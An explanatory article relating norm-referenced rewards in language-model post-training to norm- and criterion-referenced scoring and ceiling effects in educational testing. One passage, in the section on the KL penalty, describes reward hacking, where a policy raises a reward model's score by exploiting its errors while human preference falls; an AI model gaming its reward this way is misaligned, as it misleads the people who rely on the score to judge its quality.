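# Norm-referenced rewards and ceiling effects: training a model beyond its reference

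## How models are trained against a reference

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and writes a continuation. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and then turn it into an assistant in a phase called post-training. Much of post-training consists of scoring the model's outputs and adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is often relative, meaning that it depends on whether a judge prefers the output to another output for the same prompt. That other output frequently comes from an older or different model, called the reference.

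Educational testers call such scores norm-referenced, as opposed to criterion-referenced scores, which show whether a performance meets a stated standard. Test makers have long dealt with tests that stop distinguishing between people who have become too skilled for them, and comparisons with a reference can fail in the same way as a model improves.

### From verdicts to a trained model

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that attempts with high rewards become more frequent. Researchers call the program in training the policy. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over outputs. Given a prompt, it assigns some probability to every possible output, and the model writes an answer by drawing one output according to those probabilities. Training moves probability from some outputs to others, using only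 the outputs the policy produces, so a brilliant answer that is never drawn earns no reward and has no effect on training.

The rules of chess supply the reward, but no rule settles which of two summaries is better, so that takes a judge. The judge may be a person, a language model with written instructions, or a reward model, which is a network that has learned to predict people's verdicts and gives any output a single score. Training that gets its reward from human verdicts is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is now only one part of post-training, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places it alongside supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers) and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF is used for people's preferences about style and manner, which are the hardest part to write down.

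The procedure has three steps, which an early OpenAI project illustrates. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted a model to summarise Reddit posts, whose writers often add a short summary of their own. They began with supervised fine-tuning, training models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to imitate those human summaries on a filtered set of about 123,000 posts, which gave them a decent starting policy.

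Hired labellers then read a post with two summaries and chose the better one. Some summaries were the human originals, and the rest came from the starting policy, later versions of it and various baselines. The published dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. The team used these to train a reward model, which began as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs one number.

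The third step needed no labellers. The policy wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) repeatedly shifted the policy a little towards whatever scored well. People later compared the results with the human-written reference summaries. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way 61 per cent of the time, and those of a model ten times its size trained only by imitation 43 per cent of the time.

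Two years later, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same recipe to a wide range of requests and turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the first step and ranked model outputs for the second. To save reading time, each contractor ranked four to nine outputs at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

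### What a reward score means

A labeller's verdict is "this one", and the reward has to be a number. The usual bridge between them is a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden strength, and that the judge picks output *a* over output *b* with a probability equal to *a*'s share of their combined strength. Write each strength as e raised to a score r, divide through, and the formula becomes

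P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid converts any difference between two outputs' scores into the probability that the first output wins. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, 1 gives 73, 2 gives 88 and 4.6 gives 99. Equivalently, the difference is the logarithm of the odds that the first output wins.

Developers fit a reward model by looking for the scores that make the labellers' choices most probable. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.01 when the model ranks the pair correctly by a margin of 4.6, which leaves almost nothing to correct, and 4.6 when it ranks the pair incorrectly by the same margin.

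The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding a thousand to every score changes none of them, as Lambert points out. The developer can therefore choose where to put zero. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues, noting that the loss is "invariant to shifts in reward", did the same with their contractors' example answers. On such a scale, a score of 2 means that a summary should beat one scoring zero 88 times in 100, not that it has a fixed amount of quality.

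Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding a different amount to the scores for each prompt, rather than the same amount for all prompts, also leaves the predicted preferences and the best policy unchanged. Labellers only compare outputs for the same prompt, so their verdicts can't be used to tell whether a score of 3 on one post is better than a score of 1 on another.

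The unit, by contrast, is informative, since each extra point multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.7, but it depends on a strong assumption. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example in which A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then requires A to beat C about 78 per cent of the time. Real judges' preferences may not fit this pattern. Judges may even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no set of scores fits.

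### The penalty for moving away

One could let the third step chase the highest average reward and leave it at that. RLHF normally subtracts a penalty. The policy should maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ anchor),

where the anchor is a second model that stays fixed, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and β is a number that sets how much the divergence costs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already has this arrangement, with the policy starting as a copy of its anchor, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) still gives the objective in the same form.

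KL divergence measures how differently two models distribute their probability. It is the average, over outputs sampled from the policy, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each output is under the policy than under the anchor. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. An output ten times likelier under the policy adds 2.3 to the sum being averaged. The measure is asymmetric. A policy that keeps only half of the anchor's outputs, counted by probability, in their original proportions has a divergence of just 0.7, while a policy that often writes what the anchor would almost never write has a very large one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes the KL term as a penalty on making likely what was unlikely under the anchor.

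Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty for two reasons. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. They also tested looser penalties, using an earlier version of their reward model. As the penalty loosened, people at first liked the summaries better, but then liked them less while the reward kept rising. With the loosest penalties, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. This is reward hacking, a rise in the measured reward that comes from the reward model's errors.

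Without an anchor, the policy keeps drifting from its starting model. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, and no anchor. The policy's divergence from its starting model kept rising, from about 0.25 to about 0.74 over 400 rounds. In a run using PPO with a penalty, the divergence settled around 0.43.

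The policy that best meets this objective gives each output its probability under the anchor, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. "Direct Preference Optimization" (Rafailov et al., 2023) bases its method on this exact solution. Suppose the anchor writes a plain summary 99 per cent of the time and an excellent one 1 per cent of the time, and the excellent one scores one point higher. The best policy writes the excellent summary 2.7 per cent of the time with β at 1, and 99.6 per cent of the time with β at 0.1. The developer can therefore lower β to let the policy move further from the anchor towards higher-scoring outputs. Whatever the value of β, the only outputs the best policy rules out are those to which the anchor gives no probability.

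### Two jobs under one name

"Reference model" usually means the KL anchor, but it can also mean the comparison reference, which is the model or set of outputs that the judge compares with the policy's outputs. Many projects use the same model for both, which makes the two easy to confuse. Zhang and Ranganath's terminology adds to the confusion because they call the comparison reference an "anchor".

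*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to write long texts, using a reward reference that could differ from the KL anchor. Each assignment had several stored texts, one from the policy before training and others from larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. A language model judged the policy's new text against one of these, and the policy received 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Training also included a KL penalty with a β of 0.001. If the anchor is the policy's own starting version, as is customary, a policy compared with GPT-4o's text gains reward by beating GPT-4o and loses some by departing from a far smaller model. Replacing GPT-4o with a weaker writer would make wins easier but leave the penalty for departing from the small model unchanged.

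*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) restates a general objective by Azar and colleagues in which the opponent's outputs come from one distribution, μ, and the penalty refers to another, π_ref. The objective does not require μ and π_ref to be the same.

The reference in a comparison can also be a single answer rather than a rival model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) includes an option to pick one of the policy's own outputs at random and compare all the others with it, which takes fewer comparisons than judging every pair. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a prompt for a judge to compare the policy's answer with a stored high-quality answer and give a verdict and a critique. The critique goes back to a model that sees only its own answer, so the prompt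 forbids any hint that a second one exists.

In the summarisation project, the third step used no explicit reference, since the reward model scored each summary by itself. This works because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the average log odds of beating the reference's outputs equal the policy's score minus the reference's average score. The reference's average doesn't depend on the policy, so it can be left out. Zhang and Ranganath prove a stronger result about the win rate, which is the probability that the judge prefers the policy's output to the reference's. Where the Bradley–Terry model holds, and with the KL penalty set aside, the policy with the highest win rate against one reference has the highest win rate against all of them. In theory, then, a weak reference and a strong one lead to the same best policy. Training may not reach that policy, however, and in their experiments, how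 well the optimisation had gone predicted the final win rate better than the choice of objective did.

The KL anchor limits how far the policy can move for a given gain in reward, while the comparison reference limits how much reward is left to gain. A developer who finds the anchor too tight can lower β or move the anchor, but neither change makes the comparison reference stronger. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the two changes and finds that periodic "reference resets", which move the anchor during training, worked better than lowering β on a schedule.

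### Ninety-nine wins in a hundred

A developer might train a new summarisation model to beat its older one. Both models summarise the same post, a judge picks the better summary, and the new model receives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The new model might win half the time at the start of training and 99 times in 100 some weeks later.

The new model is now 4.6 points ahead of the old one on the Bradley–Terry scale, which means it wins 99 per cent of comparisons. Suppose it finds a way to write summaries that are one point better still. At the start of training, that improvement would have raised its win rate from 50 to 73 per cent, and training would have strongly reinforced it. Now it raises the win rate only from 99 to 99.6 per cent. Good and excellent summaries both almost always beat the old model's and receive a reward of 1, so only rare losses distinguish them. Those losses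 may be judging errors, since even the researchers in the Reddit project agreed with one another on only 73 per cent of comparisons.

The anchor makes this worse. If the reward is the win probability and β is 0.1, the formula for the best policy shows that a one-point improvement multiplies an output's odds, relative to the anchor, by about 10 when the two models are evenly matched. When the trained model wins 99 per cent of the time, the same improvement multiplies them by only 1.07, and the penalty almost cancels the incentive to improve. A smaller β would restore the incentive in theory, but the developer observes only wins and losses, not win probabilities, and nearly all the outcomes are wins.

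People who use win rates to measure models have long avoided this problem by choosing the baseline carefully. Ouyang and colleagues chose one whose performance was "near the middle of the pack", where wins and losses are both common enough to be informative. During training, however, the policy's win rate against a fixed reference moves away from the middle as the policy improves.

When the new model wins almost every comparison, it can learn little more from a reward based on win rate, which barely differs between a lead of 4.6 points and one of 5.6. A reward based on the lead itself would still distinguish the two. But someone would have to estimate that lead from comparisons that almost all end the same way, and the judge would have to be able to tell a good summary from a superb one.

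## Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scores in testing

A win rate of 99 per cent shows a developer how a new summarisation model compares with an old one, but not how good its summaries are. Test results can have the same limitation. Rowley and Macpherson, in *Criterion-referenced Measurement*, describe a man whose dog kept jumping over the back fence. He took the dog to a testing agency to find out how high to build a new fence. The detailed results rated the dog about average for Australian dogs, well above average for dachshunds and a little below average for greyhounds, but didn't include how high it could jump.

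The agency's scores were all norm-referenced. The owner needed a criterion-referenced score, such as 1.4 metres, which describes how high the dog can jump regardless of how other dogs perform.

The American psychologist Robert Glaser introduced the distinction to a wide audience in a short 1963 paper. *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014), a retrospective by the testing specialist W. James Popham, explains why Glaser wanted it. During the Second World War, Glaser had tested bomber-crew trainees by ranking them against earlier trainees. This worked well because their scores were spread out and the forces had limited places to fill. He later took up programmed instruction, in which pupils work through small steps and must get each one right before moving on. Its designers kept rewriting the materials until almost everyone learned them. Most scores were then near the top of the test,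 so ranking them against one another made no sense.

Glaser described achievement as a line from no proficiency to perfect performance, with each point tied to particular tasks a person at that point can do. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, quotes Glaser's central statement that a criterion-referenced measure gives information about competence "independent of reference to the performance of others". Six years after Glaser's paper, Popham and Husek defined such measures as those that establish a person's "status with respect to some criterion".

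### Four scores for one pupil

Popham's retrospective uses a spelling test to illustrate the criterion-referenced reading of a score. A class spends the year on 250 hard words and then takes a test on a representative sample of them. A pupil who spells 90 per cent of the sample correctly has probably mastered about 90 per cent of the 250.

To get a norm-referenced score, the school compares her result with those of a norm group of earlier pupils. Her percentile rank is the percentage of that group she outscored. Her 90 per cent might put her at the 78th percentile, but it could also put her at the 98th or the 30th, depending on how well the norm group could spell.

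A standard score expresses her distance from the norm group's average in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the group's scores spread. If the group averaged 80 per cent with a standard deviation of 13, her standard score is (90 − 80) / 13, or 0.77. When the group's scores follow a bell curve, 0.77 corresponds to the 78th percentile. IQ scores are standard scores converted to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On that scale, she would get 112.

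On a bell curve, equal steps in standard scores produce smaller percentile gains near the top. A pupil who moves from the average to one standard deviation above it rises from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Moving from two standard deviations above the average to three raises her only from the 97.7th percentile to the 99.9th.

An ipsative score compares a person's performance with their own past performance. A pupil who spelled 60 per cent of the words correctly in September and now spells 90 per cent has gained 30 points. That figure doesn't depend on other pupils' results or on any standard of good spelling. A classmate who went from 10 to 40 per cent gained just as much but still misspells most of the words.

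### How the intended reading shapes the test

The same test can produce both norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scores. For that reason, Popham argues in *Popham on the Types of Test* that, strictly speaking, there are no norm-referenced or criterion-referenced tests, only norm-referenced or criterion-referenced interpretations. A school district might write a test to find out what its pupils have mastered, then use several years of results to draw up percentile tables. The district can then interpret scores on the same questions both ways. Popham also shows how similar the two interpretations can sound. "Scored better than 85 per cent of the norm group" resembles "mastered 85 per cent of the content", but neither statement implies the other.

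How scores will be interpreted affects which questions go into a test. According to a psychology manual from Lumen Learning, developers of norm-referenced tests look for questions that spread people out and are likely to discard those that everyone passes or everyone fails. A one-mark question that everyone answers correctly adds one mark to every total, so it doesn't change anyone's rank. More generally, if a share p of pupils answers such a question correctly, the variance of the marks on it is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of them succeed, about 0.05 when 95 per cent do and zero when all do.

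Popham and Husek argued that a criterion-referenced test should keep a question that everyone answers correctly if the question belongs to the subject. Suppose every candidate in an examination for pilots knows what to do when an engine fails. An examiner who only wants to rank the candidates can drop that question, but one who wants to know whether they can fly safely has to keep it, because the next candidate may not know the answer. Dropping such questions year after year also makes a test a steadily worse record of what pupils have learned, because they include the questions on whatever teachers taught best.

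A test of mastery has the opposite problem. If teaching has gone well, most students score near the top, so their percentile ranks depend on a few small mistakes. One test can support both norm-referenced and criterion-referenced interpretations, but it seldom supports both well.

### A criterion is not a pass mark

In the sense that most specialists settled on, the "criterion" in "criterion-referenced" is the domain, meaning the body of knowledge or skill from which the questions come. In the spelling example, the criterion is the 250 words. People often take it to be the score needed to pass, but that is a cut score, a point that someone chooses on the score scale, such as the 90 per cent at which the school calls a pupil proficient. The school can report that a pupil knows 70 per cent of the words without setting a cut score.

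Glass traces the confusion to an accident of timing. Glaser told him he had borrowed "criterion" from older work on testing, where it meant the real-life behaviour a test should predict, such as a cashier's speed and accuracy. But in 1962 Robert Mager had published a very popular guide to writing teaching objectives, which asked teachers to state a minimum acceptable performance, such as solving seven linear equations in thirty minutes. Popham and Husek drew on both men, and their definition followed the word "criterion" with "i.e., performance standard". By 1976, four of the five papers at a conference session on criterion-referenced testing were about setting cut scores.

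Glass is rather lenient toward Glaser, whose 1963 paper does at one point call for "minimum levels of performance". Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, finds two ideas in that paper, absolute standards and specified content, which later writers stressed to different degrees. Popham agrees that Glaser was ambiguous and admits that he and Husek did not resolve the ambiguity.

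Confusing a cut score with a domain matters because the cut score is much harder to defend. Glass describes a reading test in which second-grade pupils hear a word and mark it on a list of three. In the norm group, 88 per cent could find "girl" but only 56 per cent could find "firm", although both questions test the same narrow skill of recognising a vowel followed by r. Requiring eight correct answers out of ten would therefore be lenient if the questions were like "girl" and harsh if they were like "firm".

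The pass mark that expert judges set can depend heavily on the method they use. Glass reports an experiment by Andrews and Hecht in which eight judges set the pass mark for a national certifying examination twice, using two established methods. In the first, the judges crossed out the wrong answers that a borderline candidate should be able to reject. In the second, they grouped the questions by relevance and difficulty and estimated how many in each group such a candidate would answer correctly. The first method put the pass mark at 46 per cent and the second at 69 per cent. Using rough assumptions about the spread of scores, Glass calculated that 63 per cent of candidates would pass under the first method and 7 per cent under the second.

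Some pass marks are norm-referenced. California once offered an examination that let pupils over 16 leave high school early, and the state set the pass mark at the score of the median graduating senior. A pupil who passed had done better than half of that group, regardless of how much the group knew.

### Why a licence needs a standard

Ranking makes sense when the number of places is fixed. Popham's example is a teacher who must choose five pupils for a special mathematics programme. Glass notes that American civil service examinations worked the same way: officials went down the list of candidates until they had filled every job.

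Ranking candidates is a poor way to award licences. Imagine a board that examines 100 nurses a year on 50 drug-dose calculations, and suppose that those who get fewer than 45 right are a danger to patients. In a strong year 70 candidates reach 45, and in a weak year 10 do. If the board always licenses the best 30, it turns away 40 safe nurses in the strong year and licenses 20 dangerous ones in the weak year. In an even worse year, the top candidate might get only 41 right and still be unsafe. A board with a fixed standard of 45 would license 70 nurses in the strong year, 10 in the weak year and none in the worst year.

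The example depends on 45 being the right pass mark, and Glass doubts that licensing authorities know what the right pass mark is. He sees little reason to think that roads would be less safe if written driving tests allowed two or three times as many errors. He also says that pass marks for barbers, dentists and physicians depend almost entirely on labour-market demand. If so, a licensing examination that appears to apply a fixed standard can in effect rank candidates against each other. But his objection applies to the choice of pass mark, not to the use of criterion-referenced scores. Even if nobody can say whether the pass mark should be 43 or 46, a board that knows a candidate got 20 of 50 doses wrong has information that it could not get from a rank.

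### How norms age

A norm-referenced score depends on when the norm group took the test. In the 1980s a doctor named John Jacob Cannell noticed that West Virginia's third-grade pupils were at the 65th percentile nationally and its sixth-grade pupils at the 62nd. Yet the state had the second-lowest income per head in the country and the third-lowest scores on a college entrance test. Cannell wondered which state was below average if West Virginia was above it.

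Cannell (1987) wrote to all fifty states and reported in *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools* that none scored below the test publishers' national norm at elementary level, apart from an occasional subject or grade. He also found that 82 per cent of the 3,503 school districts for which he had results scored above it. The finding became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Every pupil in the country could in principle beat the average, because the publishers compared pupils with a norm group from the past and replaced that group only every eight to ten years.

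The publishers said that children had improved and the norms were out of date. Rothman (1988), in *Pupil Gains Not Just Mythical, Test Publisher Says Study Shows*, described a study by one publisher, CTB/McGraw-Hill. Pupils who took its main test in 1987 scored on average 14 percentile points higher in mathematics than a comparison group from 1981, and about 7 points higher in reading. Daniel Koretz of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, objected that the 1987 pupils were not a random sample. They came from schools that used the test, where teachers might have been preparing them for it.

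Cannell didn't believe the publishers' claim that old norms explained the high scores either, because Arkansas and Oklahoma had both scored in the 60s on one test in its first year of use, when its norms were new. He suspected that the norm groups were unrepresentative, since they had no special preparation and included more pupils with special needs than the groups that schools later tested. He attributed the steady rise in scores to schools teaching the questions, which stayed the same for years. When Washington, D.C., replaced a seventeen-year-old edition with a newer one, its elementary scores fell by 20 percentile points.

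That fall could have come from harder norms, unfamiliar questions or both. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, separated the two by giving an old test again in a large, poor urban district that had changed tests after 1986. In third-grade mathematics, the median school's score dropped from 4.25 to 3.7 with the change. (These are grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the score of a typical pupil seven months into third grade.) By 1990 it had climbed back to about 4.3 on the new test. The researchers then gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 of the district's schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months lower than in 1986 on the same test and norms.

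So ageing norms can't have caused the decline. It's also unlikely that pupils made no effort because the test didn't count, since the researchers also gave them a parallel version of the district's current test, and the results were almost the same as the official ones. The decline doesn't prove that the children had become worse at mathematics, because their schools had presumably prepared pupils for the old test in 1986 and had since switched to preparing them for the new one. The results of the parallel version also suggest that pupils hadn't just memorised particular questions. This fits Shepard's view in *Will National Tests Improve Student Learning?* that long practice with one kind of question in one format is more to blame than outright cheating.

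That was only one district, and its reading scores on the new test never recovered. The wider evidence points to a mixture of causes. Shepard cites Linn, Graue and Sanders, who followed up Cannell's survey and found that states reported larger gains than those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test whose questions stay secure. Since scores rose on the federal test too, some of the improvement may have been real. In *Assessments and Accountability (Condensed version)*, Linn (2001) lists old norms, reused test forms, the exclusion of some pupils and narrow teaching as possible reasons for rising scores, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. Richard Phelps places the emphasis differently in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, where he blames lax test security, whether or not much depended on the results.

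### What renorming hides

Publishers replace an old norm group by renorming: they give the test to a new sample of pupils and recalculate the percentiles. In the CTB/McGraw-Hill study, a second-grade pupil at the 68th percentile in mathematics on the 1981 norms was at the 50th percentile on the 1987 norms. If her school changed to the newer norms, she would drop 18 percentile points for the same performance.

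The new figure better shows how she compares with other children today, provided that the new sample is sound, which Koretz doubted. But it no longer shows how today's children compare with those of 1981. A school at the 50th percentile stays there through every renorming if it improves or declines exactly as fast as the rest of the country. Similarly, a language model that always competes with its own latest version could win about half the time for as long as it kept improving.

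Publishers of intelligence tests reset the average score to 100 whenever they renorm a test, so the average American had an IQ of about 100 in both 1932 and 1978. In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn gathered studies in which the same people had taken two tests with norms from different years. They tended to score higher against the older norms, and Flynn calculated from the differences that Americans had gained nearly 14 points over those 46 years. An average American in 1978 would have scored about 114 against the 1932 norms, around the 82nd percentile.

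Psychologists named this rise the Flynn effect and still argue about its causes. Flynn doubted that people had become so much more intelligent and thought the tests measured something narrower. The published averages could not show the rise, because each renorming reset them to 100. Flynn found it only because researchers had given old and new tests to the same people.

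## Ceiling effects and how test makers raise the ceiling

Renorming changes the group with which test makers compare a pupil, but not the questions. If a pupil answers every question correctly, comparing her with a new group can't show how much more she could have done. Testers call this a ceiling effect, where a measure loses its ability to distinguish between performances near or above its upper limit.

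A ceiling effect comes from a test being too easy for the people taking it, not from norm-referencing. Suppose two pupils can each spell all 250 words on a class list, and one of them could also spell a thousand harder words. Both have a criterion-referenced score of 100 per cent, and both have the same percentile rank. A stronger norm group would lower both ranks by the same amount. A list of harder words would separate the two pupils on either kind of score, whoever was in the norm group.

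Converting percentile ranks to standard scores can spread out the ranks that bunch together near the top, but no conversion can separate two pupils who gave identical answers.

### How much one question can reveal

Item response theory is the branch of testing that works out which questions are too easy for whom. ("Item" is the testers' word for a question.) It treats each answer as a matter of chance, with odds that depend on the person and the question:

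P(correct) = sigmoid(a(θ − b)).

Here θ (theta) is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the question's discrimination, which sets how quickly the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time. Someone one point above it answers correctly 73 per cent of the time if a is 1, and 88 per cent if a is 2.

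The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, which gives every question the same discrimination. When a is 1, it is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question in place of the opponent, and a pupil "beats" the question by answering it correctly. As with reward scores, only differences matter, so the tester can put zero anywhere. A plain count of correct answers depends on how hard the questions are. Schneider and Krüger (2026) explain in *An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* that the Rasch model is attractive because it estimates people's abilities separately from the difficulty of the questions, aiming for a scale that stays the same whichever group takes the test.

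The theory also puts a number on how much a tester learns from an answer. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity, and for one answer and one person's ability it equals

a²P(1 − P).

When a is 1, a question's information is 0.25 if the person has an even chance of answering correctly and about 0.01 if the chance is 99 per cent. A tester who already expects a correct answer learns very little from getting one. The information from separate questions adds up, and a larger total means a smaller error in the estimated ability.

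Take a test of five questions with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, all with a discrimination of 1. The formulas give these results for four pupils:

| Ability | Expected score out of 5 | Information | Chance of full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 0.85 | 1% |
| 1 | 3.33 | 0.79 | 8% |
| 4 | 4.81 | 0.18 | 82% |
| 5 | 4.92 | 0.07 | 93% |

A pupil whose ability rises from 0 to 1 can expect to score about 0.83 points more, while a pupil whose ability rises from 4 to 5 can expect only 0.12 more. The tester would need nearly twelve such tests to measure the top pupil's ability as precisely as one test measures the ability of the pupil at 0.

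Replacing a test's questions with more sharply discriminating ones of the same difficulty makes the test less precise for the strongest pupils. Doubling the discrimination a from 1 to 2 quadruples the information a question gives about a pupil whose ability matches its difficulty. For a pupil four points above that difficulty, it cuts the information to about a thirteenth, because she becomes almost certain to answer correctly.

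### The trouble with a perfect score

A tester can estimate a pupil's ability by finding the ability level that would make the pupil's answers most probable, which is called the maximum-likelihood estimate. On the five-question test, a pupil with four correct answers gets an estimate of about 1.9.

When a pupil answers all five questions correctly, the maximum-likelihood estimate of her ability is infinite, because a higher ability always makes full marks more likely. The chance of full marks is 30 per cent at an ability of 2, 82 per cent at 4, 93 per cent at 5 and 99.95 per cent at 10. Her answers put a rough lower bound on her ability but no upper bound.

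Testers can get a finite number by adding a prior, an assumption made before seeing any answers about how ability is distributed. A bell-curve prior makes very high abilities improbable from the start. If the curve has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most probable ability for the pupil with full marks is about 1.4. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, it is about 2.6. The difference comes entirely from the prior, and under either prior everyone with full marks gets the same estimate.

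When pupils score below full marks, a tester can sometimes learn more about their ability from which questions they got right. In the Rasch model, pupils with the same number of correct answers always get the same ability estimate. When questions differ in discrimination, the estimate can also depend on which ones a pupil got right. *Differentiating Among High-Achieving Learners* (LeBeau, Assouline and colleagues, 2019) used each pupil's pattern of right and wrong answers to widen the range of ability estimates for 1,893 high-achieving pupils in the fourth to sixth grades. The method cannot separate pupils who got every question right, because their patterns are identical.

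### What happens when people ignore the ceiling

Differences among the very best pupils appear to matter. Even within the top 1 per cent, higher scores go with greater accomplishments in adulthood, according to the Jack Kent Cooke Foundation's *Above-Level Testing is an Important Tool for Assessing the Educational Needs* (2018). Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, reviewed the idea that ability stops contributing to creative achievement above some threshold and found little consistent evidence for it. A test on which all these pupils tie would make that idea look better supported than it is.

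Even a few perfect scores can distort a study this way. In *Cognitive Ability and Non-Ability Trait Predictors of Academic Achievement*, researchers gave ninth-graders a version of an ability test meant for able ninth-graders and average tenth-graders. Fewer than about 5 per cent got full marks on any part. The researchers still warn that their correlations with later achievement are too low, because pupils of different abilities got the same score.

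Ceiling effects can also matter to teachers, whose employers may judge them by their pupils' test scores. Economists often use these scores to estimate a teacher's "value added", as Jacob and Rothstein (2016) note in *The Measurement of Student Ability in Modern Assessment Systems*. The usual method predicts each pupil's score from how pupils with similar earlier scores did, and credits the teacher with the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Many teachers suspect that this is unfair to those with strong classes. Resch and Isenberg (2018), in *How do Test Scores at the Ceiling Affect Value-Added Estimates?*, describe the conventional wisdom that pupils with very high scores have "no room to grow" and so lower even very good teachers' estimates.

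A ceiling can lower the prediction along with the scores, so it can bring teachers' value-added estimates closer together without lowering all of them. Suppose three teachers have equally able classes, which would average 94, 100 and 106 on a test without a ceiling. Measured against the average of the three, the teachers' value added is −6, 0 and +6. Now suppose that nobody can score above 98 and, for simplicity, that all pupils in a class score the same. The class averages become 94, 98 and 98, and the estimates become about −2.7, +1.3 and +1.3. The best teacher now looks no better than the middle one, whose estimate rises slightly, and the weakest looks less weak.

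In *Value Added to What?*, Koedel and Betts (2010) tested how severe a ceiling has to be before it affects estimates of teachers' value added. They imposed artificial ceilings on pupils' test scores and estimated the value added again. The estimates hardly changed over a wide range of ceilings, but they changed significantly once the ceilings approached those of minimum-competency tests, which are so easy that most pupils should pass.

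This result is reassuring for most school tests, and it makes sense because if one pupil in ten reaches the top score, the other nine pupils' scores still show how well the class is doing. When most of a class reaches the top score, too few scores are left to show this. That can happen to one teacher even if the test suits the rest of the state. Evidence Based Education (2025) describes a current project on how ceilings affect these estimates and what a fairer method might be.

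Sheri Lederman, who taught fourth grade in a Long Island school district, had a class of this sort. In 2012–13 New York State gave her 14 points out of 20 for her pupils' growth and rated her "effective". A year later it gave her 1 point and rated her "ineffective", although 61 per cent of her pupils met the state's standard in English and 72 per cent in mathematics, against a state average of 31 per cent. She sued. In his decision, *In the Matter of the Application of Sheri G. Lederman* (2016), Judge Roger McDonough recounts her example of a pupil who had scored 394 in third-grade mathematics, at the 100th percentile. The state's model predicted 399 for the fourth grade. The pupil got 64 questions right and 2 wrong, which came to 377 points, and Lederman got a growth score of 27 out of 100 for that pupil. A careless slip on those two questions could easily have counted as poor teaching.

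In reply, the state's economist picked the 100 teachers whose pupils' earlier scores were closest to those of Lederman's pupils. The model rated 85 of them effective or highly effective and only 3 ineffective. Statewide, according to one of Lederman's experts, the model always put 84 per cent of teachers in the top two categories and 7 per cent in the lowest. So teachers with classes like hers were no more likely than others to get the worst rating. This counts against the claim that the model gave low ratings to everyone who taught strong pupils, but it doesn't show that Lederman's score was accurate. Another of her experts pointed out that small classes like hers lead to large errors.

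Education Week (2016) reported that McDonough found the score arbitrary and capricious and struck it from the records, but declined to throw out the state's method because the state had already suspended the use of such scores for four years. The New York State School Boards Association's *Court rules in favor of teacher who challenged APPR score* (2016) adds that he faulted the state for not explaining the "wild, statistically significant swing" between the two years, and that he noted the model could especially distort scores for teachers of high-performing classes.

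Lederman's experts also objected to the fixed 7 per cent, since some teachers would be rated "ineffective" even if every pupil in New York improved. Harder questions would address the complaint about the ceiling but not this one, which is about norm-referencing.

### Harder questions and older pupils' tests

If the five questions had difficulties of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, a pupil who improved from 4 to 5 could again expect 0.83 more points. But a pupil at 0 could now expect only 0.19 points out of 5, and the tester would learn as little about her as he learned about the pupil at 4 from the old test. This is a floor effect, the same problem at the other end of the scale. A publisher can include both sets of questions, but the test is then longer, and most pupils find many of the questions much too easy or much too hard.

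Hard questions are also difficult to calibrate. To find out how hard a question is, a publisher has to give it to people who sometimes get it right and sometimes don't. A pupil of ability 0 has a 0.7 per cent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 5. By the information formula, the publisher would need about 38 such pupils to learn as much about the question as it would from one pupil of ability 5, and pupils of ability 5 are very rare.

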